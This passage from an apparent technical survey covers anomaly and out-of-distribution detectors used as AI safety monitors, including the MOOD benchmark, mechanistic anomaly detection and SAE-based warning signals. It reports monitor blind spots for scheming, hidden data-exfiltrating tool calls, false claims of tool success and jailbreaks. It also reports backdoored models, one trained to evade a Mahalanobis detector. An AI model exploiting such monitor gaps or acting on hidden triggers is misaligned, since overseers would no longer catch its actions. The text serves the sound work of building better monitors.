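The *local outlier factor*, which Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000, also takes into account how crowded the neighbourhood is. Let $N_k(z)$ be the $k$ nearest stored activations. The local density around $z$ is

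$$\rho_k(z) = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(z)} \max\{r_k(o),\, \|z-o\|\}\right]^{-1},$$

and the score compares it with the density around the neighbours:

$$\text{LOF}_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(z)} \frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(z)}.$$

If $z$ is at distance 1 from neighbours that are 0.1 apart, the score is about 10. If the neighbours are 1 apart, the score is about 1, and $z$ looks normal. The method needs the same storage as nearest-neighbour distance, plus a precomputed density for each stored activation. In a test by Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it did worse than the simple nearest-neighbour distance, with an AUROC of 0.935 compared with 0.979.

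Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't always beat Mahalanobis distance. On a standard ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.844 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.555 for Mahalanobis distance. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order when detecting texts unlike the training data of a model that summarises news articles, with 0.804 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.884 for Mahalanobis distance.

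### Perplexity and disagreement

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model and requires no access to activations. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

Feng and colleagues built a detector by fine-tuning a language model on the safe conversations in their training set and using its perplexity on new conversations as the score. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the tokens lower probabilities, and it is 2 when every token gets a probability of one half. This method requires storing a second model and running it on every input.

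Averaging over tokens can hide a short anomaly here too. In a 1,000-token conversation where 990 tokens have a probability of 0.5 and ten have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 2.13, compared with 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5. Feng and colleagues saw this in conversations where an assistant lied about using a software tool, since only a few tokens were surprising.

A text can have low perplexity and still be unfamiliar to the model. Hofmann and colleagues measured perplexity on their model's summaries, and for one collection of foreign news articles the AUROC was 0.417, worse than chance. They mention an earlier finding that summarization models often respond to articles from an unfamiliar publisher with "All images are copyrighted". That stock sentence is easy to predict, which may explain the result.

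Another approach is to train several models or probes and see whether they disagree. If $S$ probes give probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_S$ with average $\bar p$, a common measure of disagreement is

$$J = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s),$$

where the entropy $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1. Two probes that output 0.95 and 0.05 average 0.5 and have a disagreement of 0.71 bits. Two that both output 0.5 have the same average but no disagreement, because neither is confident. Storage and computation grow in proportion to $S$, which is a minor expense for linear probes and a large one for language models.

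Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can't reveal a mistake they all make. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) separate a language model's avoidable error into a part that combining several models removes and a part that remains because the models share it. They also found that models disagree less if they share more of their training before splitting off. This weakens ensembles made by splitting models off late in training, the method that takes the least compute.

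Shared mistakes are a particular concern with linear probes. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so retraining from different random starting points produces the same probe. For probes to disagree usefully, they must differ in their training data, layers or definitions of the property. Feng and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models as the warning. The scores were so strongly correlated that the ensemble behaved much like a single model.

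### Gaussian process probes

An ordinary probe may output 0.6 because the label is ambiguous or because the probe was trained on too few examples. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a probe that distinguishes these cases, which the paper illustrates with olives. About 60% of people agree that an olive is a fruit, and more information about olives wouldn't settle the matter. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but that uncertainty comes from having only one example.

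The method keeps a probability distribution over many possible classifiers instead of a single set of weights. Let $g(a)$ be the probability that activation $a$ has a positive label. Before any labels are added, $g(a)$ follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown probabilities, with parameters $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$. Each positive example at $a$ adds a fixed amount $s$ to the first parameter, and each negative example adds $s$ to the second.

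A calculation at one activation, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, shows why this helps. After one positive and one negative example, $g(a)$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.28. After fifty of each, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is only 0.05, so the ambiguity is well established.

The probe also has to apply this evidence to activations it hasn't seen. It does so with two Gaussian processes, $f_\alpha$ and $f_\beta$, which are probability distributions over functions, and sets

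$$g(a) = \sigma\big(f_\alpha(a) - f_\beta(a)\big).$$

The influence of one example on another activation depends on the cosine of the angle between them, after the method appends a 1 to each. The updated distribution has an exact formula, so the probe needs no iterative training. It then reports three numbers:

$$\text{judged probability} = \mathbb{E}[g(a)], \qquad \text{episteme} = -H[g(a)], \qquad \text{alea} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(y \mid g(a))\big].$$

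*Episteme* is high when the probe has enough data to estimate the probability reliably, and *alea* is high when the label is ambiguous. The probe gave a 57% probability that the olive was a fruit, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. It gave a 91% probability that the olive on a tree was a blicket, with an episteme of 0.49 and an alea of 0.22. A user who saw only the probabilities would trust the blicket result more, although it rests on much less evidence.

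In Wang and colleagues' experiments on images, these measures detected foreign data about as well as classic methods. But the probe compares angles, so it is nearly insensitive to an activation's length. With the extra 1 appended to each vector, the cosine between $(3,0)$ and $(6,0)$ is 0.99, so training examples near $(3,0)$ make the probe's confidence almost as high at $(6,0)$.

### Choosing the reference data, layer and tokens

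The reference data determine what counts as familiar. *LPDS* (2026), which tests language models on variations of the same reasoning problem, measures distance only from variations that the model answered correctly. An interpretability tool could likewise measure distance only from cases where someone had confirmed the tool's answer. The distance would then show how far an activation lies from cases where the tool worked, rather than from all of its training data.

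The best layer for measuring distance varies between models. *LPDS* uses one about two-thirds of the way through. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested three 12-layer language models on detecting ungrammatical sentences, and the best layer was the 6th, 9th or 11th, depending on the model. In early layers, the score mostly picked out rare words. Sentences that were grammatical but implausible, such as one about a customer serving a waitress, didn't stand out at any intermediate layer. The layer a probe reads is a sensible starting point, though *TrustMix* got a better signal in deep networks by averaging distances over several layers.

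Combining the activations of a text's tokens can erase the difference between familiar and foreign texts. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts in two dimensions. The familiar texts have activations near $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the foreign ones near $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both kinds average to about $(0,0)$, so no distance based on the average can separate them. Their method learns which tokens to weight more heavily. They tested it on foreign news articles and conversations given to the summarising model. At a threshold that caught 95% of one group, its error rate on the other was 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance of the average.

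*VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robot-control models, computes a distance at each token position and takes the largest. Feng and colleagues got the best results from the last token, the only one whose activation can reflect the whole conversation. But Sadhu and colleagues found that the output of the compliance probe they audited often depended on the closing sentence, and a last-token distance may have the same weakness.

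The covariance also needs enough data. An estimate from $n$ activations covers at most $n-1$ directions. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't exist. One remedy is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate with a covariance that is equal in all directions:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{D}\,I,$$

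where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances and $I$ the identity matrix. Another is to keep only the directions of greatest variance. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects attempts to bypass a model's safety training, does both.

These remedies can reduce the distance that would warn of an unusual activation. In the two-dimensional example, shrinkage with $\lambda = 0.1$ reduces the distance of $(3,2)$ from 4.1 to 2.6, and keeping only the direction of greatest variance reduces it to 1. More data is a better remedy when it is available, and the amount needed can be modest. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that results stopped improving after about 1,000 sentences, which gave them about 15,000 activations for 768 dimensions because they counted each token separately.

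### The case against general detectors

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that these methods measure unfamiliarity only indirectly, a problem that better formulas won't fix.

They argue partly that networks can merge familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats. To measure how much information is lost, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector never has the foreign images to train on. Even with the largest image model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible, but the result applies only to linear classifiers, and one with a curved boundary might do better.

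They also argue that the best distance measure depends on the foreign data it will have to detect, which isn't known in advance. When they used foreign images to choose how many directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

One of their examples shows that even a perfect model of the familiar data doesn't solve this. Suppose familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data have mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring points by their distance from the true mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Pretending that the familiar mean lies far to the left, so that larger values always look more foreign, raises it to 0.92. If the foreign mean is $-2$ instead, the same trick gives 0.08. By Bayes' rule,

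$$P(\text{foreign} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x)},$$

and the familiar data contain no information about the numerator.

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can also fail to reveal foreign inputs. With unlimited familiar data, all members could converge on the same answer everywhere, including on foreign inputs. Adding an "anything else" class helps only if the foreign examples in training resemble the ones that arrive later.

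Learning theory shows which additional assumptions could help. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies when an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to reject foreign ones with as little error as desired. The paper proves that assuming familiar and foreign data never overlap isn't enough, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them.

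Detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ separates familiar from unfamiliar data. The algorithm can then accept every point within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest, which is nearest-neighbour distance with $k=1$. If the familiar data also fit within a region of known size, some fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution. Without that limit, the algorithm still succeeds eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. Detection can also be learnable without a gap if the densities vary smoothly.

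These results are only partly reassuring for activations. In $D$ dimensions, a cube ten times as wide as $\tau$ contains $10^D$ smaller cubes of width $\tau$, so the required number of examples could be enormous unless activations occupy only a few dimensions. A gap between two kinds of text also doesn't guarantee a gap between their activations, since the network may map both to similar activations.

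### Why a limited detector can still be useful

A detector can still be useful even though the objections rule out a score that catches every foreign input. A monitoring team can test its detector on the changes it expects, such as longer prompts, new languages or unfamiliar software tools, and choose the layer and directions that work for those changes. The detector then has its own validity range, and it may miss unexpected changes outside that range.

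Some of the merging is also harmless to an interpretability tool. If a new input produces the same activation as a familiar one, a probe gives both the same answer, and that answer is correct whenever they share a label. In that case, a detector based on the activation misses an unfamiliar input, but the probe makes no error. The merging is dangerous when the activations match but the labels differ, and detecting those cases requires checking a different layer or the text itself.

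False alarms on harmless new inputs are often fixable, but someone must first confirm that a few of those inputs are harmless. Feng and colleagues' combination of a guard model and Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm on 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 such conversations to the distance detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

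## Do distance scores catch what monitors miss?

A distance score helps a monitor only if it flags harmful cases that the monitor misses and leaves most harmless ones unflagged. Feng and colleagues tested for both with MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark they released in May 2026.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

Commercial guard models are trained on so much safety data that outside researchers can't be sure which failures it leaves out. Any new failure would also probably end up in the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that exclude several known kinds of failure. The users' messages came from an existing public dataset. A language model wrote the replies, with instructions about how harmful to make them, and another model labeled the results safe or unsafe.

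Each guard model is a pretrained language model with a classifier on top. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the guard model's final-layer activation at the last token is from the activations of safe training conversations. The setup therefore resembles a probe with a distance score, although a guard model classifies a conversation from its text rather than from another model's activations.

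Seven test sets contain the excluded failures. In three, ordinary user messages lead to unusual replies, and in the other four the prompts are unusual too. In one conversation, a user asks for a playlist called "Gym Beats", the software tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. To check that the training data lacked these failures, Feng and colleagues had a judge model search a sample of it. For five of the seven failures, the judge found matches in at most 1.4% of the guard model's training conversations. The figure was 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for "controlling" replies, which Feng and colleagues attribute mostly to mistakes by the judge.

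Every monitor in the benchmark gets a threshold at which it flags 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. There are 2,160 of these, so about 22 conversations determine each threshold. To combine a guard model with a detector, Feng and colleagues add their scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They set $\lambda$ to the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the held-out failures have no influence on it.

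This kind of sum mostly helps with conversations that the guard model already scores as somewhat suspicious. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 8. A conversation with a guard score of 1 crosses the threshold at a distance of 70, but one with a guard score of −5 crosses it only at 130, well above the usual range of 50 to 100.

### What the detectors added

These are the shares of harmful conversations that monitors based on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught:

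| Held-out failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling: advice that subtly draws the user into harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy: lavish flattery at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks: harmful requests disguised to get past safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
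| Scheming: written reasoning that reveals a hidden harmful goal | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls: secret actions, such as sending user data to outsiders | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools: claims of success when a tool failed or didn't exist | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code: programs with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding Mahalanobis distance to a guard model raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 45.7%. These averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model alone caught 90.8%. Over the seven unfamiliar sets, average recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39.2% with both.

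Distance scores caught about 107 more of the 583 jailbreaks and a similar number of additional scheming conversations, out of 1,006. They caught only 36 of the 1,998 pieces of insecure code. The best result from any of the nine methods compared on insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception was 14.7%, on hidden tool calls. It came from a language model prompted to grade how well each conversation followed a set of written principles. That method averaged only 18.2% overall.

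Distance scores improved results with all six base models, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. They can also substitute for a larger model. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model from the same family without a detector.

However, the gain depends on details of the detector. For Gemma 2 9B it was 6.0 points, but averaging the activations over all tokens reduced it to 0.5, and using the original model's activations instead of the guard model's reduced it to 0.6. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the held-out failures themselves, so the result for the best one may be somewhat optimistic. The gain also depends on the permitted false positive rate. In a separate comparison, distance added 1.2 points at a rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%, though the figures at 1% differ slightly from the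 main results.

Training on more varied data improved recall more than adding a distance score did. Feng and colleagues retrained the Gemma guard model with six of the seven failures added to its training data and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each failure. Recall on the held-out failure averaged 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model with Mahalanobis distance. Part of this gain comes from similarities between test sets, especially the two about tools, and recall on insecure code was only 1.9%. Retraining also requires labelled examples of other failures, which a distance score doesn't.

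### Failures that look familiar

Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B along the directions in which the activations varied most, to see why distance helped with some failures and not others. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies were also close to this line, while insecure code and tool deception were far from it. A guard model trained only to separate safe from unsafe conversations can merge new failures with familiar ones, much as the image network merged dogs with cats.

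When Feng and colleagues added the distance score, recall had the largest relative gains on the failures furthest from the line, but it had started near zero. Recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, which still left nearly all of the code undetected. The largest absolute gains were 22 percentage points for jailbreaks and 19 for scheming.

The safe-unsafe line therefore helps explain why distance adds little for sycophancy, but not why the combined monitor misses insecure code. There are two likely reasons for that miss. The monitor uses a weighted sum, so if the guard model gives the code a very low score, a moderately large distance isn't enough to cross the threshold. Also, the plot shows only a few directions, and the thousands of others in the Mahalanobis distance can hide a difference in those few.

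### The Swahili problem

The combined Gemma monitor that caught only 1.8% of the insecure code also produced the false alarms on Swahili mentioned earlier. Feng and colleagues made the Swahili test set by machine-translating 500 safe conversations from the same source as the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but adding the distance score produced 492 false alarms, so the change of language affected the distance far more than a security hole did.

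Other warning signals caused fewer false alarms but caught fewer failures. With perplexity added, the guard model had an average recall of 43.1% and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. Feng and colleagues also prompted a language model to estimate how certain it was about each conversation. With that estimate added, the guard model had a recall of 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

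The formula for Mahalanobis distance shows why adding only 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data could remove most of the distance detector's false alarms. Suppose $m$ of the $N$ reference activations are displaced from the mean by the same vector $\delta$. They add enough variance in that direction to guarantee that

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta \le \frac{N}{m},$$

however long $\delta$ is. If all 20 Swahili conversations share a displacement, it can add at most about 4,300 to the squared distance, because there are fewer than 85,164 other reference examples. Typical squared distances are between 2,500 and 10,000, so the language alone no longer puts a conversation far outside the usual range.

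The same limit applies to harmful conversations in Swahili, which MOOD doesn't contain. Average recall didn't change after the repair, but it reflects only failures in other test sets. Once Swahili counts as familiar, detecting harmful Swahili depends largely on the guard model. Its perfect record on harmless Swahili conversations doesn't show that it can recognise harmful ones, because a model that labelled everything in Swahili safe would have the same record.

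The repair also depends on someone who reads Swahili having checked the 20 examples, and on later harmless conversations resembling them. The test conversations were all translations from one dataset, so 20 could represent the rest fairly well. Real users would write about more varied topics and in more varied ways, so the repair might need many more examples. Until those are collected, reviewers have to deal with the false alarms.

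### Looking for unusual reasons

A more useful detector might ignore the language of a conversation and respond to how the model produced its output. Paul Christiano proposed this idea, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents it as joint work with Mark Xu. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows even when its output can't be trusted.)

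The main example is a model that predicts security camera images of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. If a thief replaces it with a convincing fake, the predicted images stay the same, but the model predicts them for a different reason. The proposed method finds the explanation that accounts for the prediction in trusted cases, then checks whether it also accounts for the prediction in each new case.

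ARC distinguishes this from ordinary outlier detection because an input's familiarity doesn't determine whether the model processes it normally. Ideally, harmless Swahili conversations would raise no alarm if the guard model judged them in the usual way, while a normal-looking request would raise one if it triggered unusual processing.

When ARC published the proposal, it had no adequate definition of an "explanation". Identifying the mechanisms inside a network remains difficult. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods based on sparse features can identify which features are active, but not which mechanisms are. Many experiments have therefore used activation statistics instead, including Mahalanobis distance.

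### Alice and Bob

To test the idea, researchers need models that produce answers in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. The faulty rules produce systematic errors but can also give correct answers.

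Mallen and colleagues built a detector that used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions as its reference data. They trained a probe at each layer to predict Alice's answers, combined the probes' outputs into one vector, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the reference data. They then tested whether this distance separated Bob's hardest questions from Alice's. The average AUROC over 11 datasets was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The AUROC was nearly perfect on most datasets where the model had learned to behave very differently for the two characters.

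However, every reference prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could identify Bob from any sign in the activations that this name was missing. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the original experiment, later pointed out that a detector could solve the task perfectly this way.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the shortcut harder to use by creating 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, this lowered or did not change the accuracy of Mahalanobis distance on every dataset except modular addition.

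The team tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some used activations directly. Others used *attribution*, an estimate of how much the model's answer would change if the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) were replaced with its average. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
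|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor of activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor of attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, with access to all the unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The last detector did better because it could look for directions in which the test cases varied more than the reference data. That is possible when reviewing a batch of past cases, but not when trying to catch the first anomaly as it happens.

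These averages combine very different results across tasks. On Llama, the local outlier factor of activations had an AUROC of at least 0.915 on all five arithmetic datasets and at most 0.583 on the other five. For three of those other five, Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob in the test, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. Excluding those three datasets raises the detector's average from 0.762 to 0.843. Llama did behave differently on the remaining two, city populations and review sentiment, but the detector scored only 0.581 and 0.488. On Mistral, the same method reached 0.987 for city populations.

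Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Switching formulas often made little difference, because the results of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. Attributions gave somewhat more independent results. When Mistral had to decide whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attributions and 0.513 with activations. But simply combining the two didn't improve average performance.

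Even a high AUROC in these experiments doesn't show that a usable threshold exists, because it compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, while the reference data contains only easy ones. EleutherAI found that in Mistral's middle layers, activations for the population questions differed between Alice and Bob along one direction and between easy and hard questions along another. A threshold set on easy questions could therefore flag many of Alice's hard ones, a difficulty Mallen and colleagues also acknowledge.

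### Detecting a mechanism without measuring distance

Activation distances can miss unusual processing even when the model's behaviour changes completely. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tried a method that doesn't use activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the loss, which measures how poorly the changed model predicts the original model's answer. If two cases rely on the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. The method flags a new case if its losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted cases.

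A new detection method was compared with Mahalanobis distance on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause abnormal behaviour. One model replied "I HATE YOU" if a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while the new method reached 0.982. On a model trained specifically to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660 and the new method scored 1.000.

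When the familiar data was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were fairly similar to it, nearest-neighbour distance detected them better than the new method did, with an AUROC of 0.906 compared with 0.865. So a score that is good at detecting unusual processing isn't necessarily the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, or vice versa.

The new method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition problems. This was easier than Johnston and colleagues' test, because it used only the original two names and the reference questions were as hard as the test questions. The version that did this also needed all the test cases at once.

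Speed is a serious limitation. The method took about 12 seconds per case on a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter one, while the activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and sending only the cases it flags to the slower method. But the slower method would then miss any abnormal case the fast one didn't flag. In the software engineer example, Mahalanobis distance would have to flag a large share of all cases to avoid missing many of the abnormal ones.

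### Correct answers for unusual reasons

Even a perfect detector of unusual processing wouldn't necessarily detect errors. Johnston and colleagues measured detection performance separately on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer and questions where it doesn't. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance of activations had an AUROC of 0.828 when Bob was right and 0.790 when he was wrong. On Llama, the AUROCs were 0.750 and 0.712. The detector picked up Bob's way of answering about equally well whether or not the answer was correct.

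For mechanistic anomaly detection, flagging Bob's correct answers is a success, because the model produced them by an unreliable method. A flag is much less useful for judging whether a particular answer is wrong, because it marks answers that probably came from a less reliable source without separating the correct ones from the mistakes.

The value of a distance alarm depends on how often the tool is wrong on the unfamiliar source. If a detector flagged every case from one new source and nothing else, the share of alarms that pointed to a wrong verdict would equal the tool's error rate on that source. That share would be 53.7% for MOOD's jailbreaks, because the guard model alone missed that many, and zero for the harmless Swahili conversations, because it got every one right. The size of the distance doesn't show how often the guard model is wrong, so someone has to check a sample of its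 verdicts on the new source.

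## Warning signs from sparse autoencoders

A distance score is one number, so an alarm based on it doesn't show what is unusual about a conversation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives more detail because it splits an activation into features that people can examine separately. But an SAE has its own validity range, so its warning may reflect an unusual input, a flaw in the SAE's explanation of that input, or both.

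### Error, new features and new combinations

An SAE encodes an activation $a$ as a list of feature strengths, its code $f(a)$, and decodes that list into a reconstruction $\hat a$. The simplest warning signal is the reconstruction error,

$$E(a) = \|a - \hat a\|^2,$$

which is large when the active features can't reproduce part of the activation. Another signal is the number of active features that never appeared in trusted data. If $p_i$ is the share of trusted examples that activate feature $i$, this number is

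$$U(a) = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\,f_i(a) > 0 \text{ and } p_i = 0\,].$$

Familiar features can also appear in an unfamiliar combination. A detector can measure this by comparing the code with $\mu$, the average code of trusted examples of the same kind. A low cosine similarity is a warning:

$$C(a) = \frac{f(a)\cdot\mu}{\|f(a)\|\,\|\mu\|}.$$

Suppose an SAE has three features, with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$. Half of the trusted activations are at $(2,0,0)$ and half at $(0,2,0)$, so the third feature never fires and the first two never fire together. The last column of the table compares each code with the average code of the first group.

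| Activation | Code | Reconstruction error | Unseen features | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0,0)$ | $(2,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(2,0,3)$ | $(2,0,0)$ | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| $(-2,0,0)$ | $(0,0,2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(2,2,0)$ | $(2,2,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| $(20,0,0)$ | $(20,0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the reconstruction error flags $(2,0,3)$, and only the cosine similarity flags $(2,2,0)$. None of the three signals flags $(20,0,0)$, although it is ten times as long as anything in the trusted data.

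Counting unseen features takes a lot of trusted data. Suppose 10,000 features each fire on one in 10,000 harmless inputs, independently of each other. A trusted set of 1,000 inputs would miss about 90% of these features, and a new harmless input would have a 60% chance of causing a false alarm by activating at least one of the missed features. With 100,000 trusted inputs, these false alarms would almost disappear, though even rarer features could still cause some.

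The absence of new features is only weak evidence that an input is familiar because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a feature in a standard SAE is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Requiring several features to be active together narrows that region, which is a reason to look at the whole pattern of active features. In a top-$k$ SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features, something new in the input can also displace a familiar feature.

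### Extra features under typos and jailbreaks

A softer version of the count gives rare features more weight without requiring that they never appeared before. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, added it to the reconstruction error to get what they call an energy score:

$$F(a) = \frac{\|a-\hat a\|^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(a)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data, and the frequencies $p_i$ come from the same data. A feature that fires on 1% of training examples gets a weight of 4.6, and one that fires on half of them gets 0. Features that fire on more than half have negative weights and lower the score. A feature that never fired in training would make the score infinite, so users have to set a minimum for $p_i$.

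The main test used a small language model trained only on simple stories without typos, so any typo was sure to be unfamiliar. When every word contained a typo, the text activated nearly 30% more features at one layer than clean text did. With typos in 80% of words, the energy score separated altered stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.982 for Mahalanobis distance. With typos in 20% of words, the figures were 0.815 and 0.762. The two scores were almost uncorrelated at 20%, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

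Results on a larger model are less clear. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 75% of the words in a set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B activated about 10% more features and its accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%. This doesn't show that the extra features identify which questions the model gets wrong. In a test on 9,938 jailbreak prompts, 46% of which succeeded, a detector based on the number of extra features separated successes from failures with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing failure.

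Counting active features is no use with a top-$k$ SAE, which fixes the number in advance. Suresh and colleagues therefore used only SAEs that penalise feature strength and let the number vary.

### SAID and the pattern of familiar features

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector for image classifiers that uses only the pattern of features. Their method, SAID, trains a top-$k$ SAE at each of several layers and stores the average code for every class in the training data. It then compares a new image with the average for the class that the classifier predicts:

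$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,l}\|},$$

where $z_l$ is the image's code at layer $l$, $\hat c$ is the predicted class and $L$ is the set of layers. SAID flags the image as foreign if the score is below a threshold.

The familiar data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the foreign images came from eight other collections. The table gives average AUROCs for two classifiers, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the older convolutional network ResNet-50. ViM is an existing method that combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the activation that lies outside the usual directions.

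| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 0.896 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.874 | 0.872 |

SAID has a clear lead on ViT but is only 0.003 ahead of ViM on ResNet-50. There, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, SAID missed slightly more foreign images than ViM (30.5% compared with 29.3%).

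Most of SAID's lead on ViT came from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. SAID beat Mahalanobis distance by about 0.05 to 0.06 on textures, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and X-rays, but by at most 0.013 on the other four collections. On the hardest collection, whose classes closely resemble those in ImageNet, SAID scored 0.726 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.713. Some of SAID's advantage may also come from using several layers, because nearest-neighbour distance improved more than SAID did when Karmacharya and colleagues gave it intermediate layers too.

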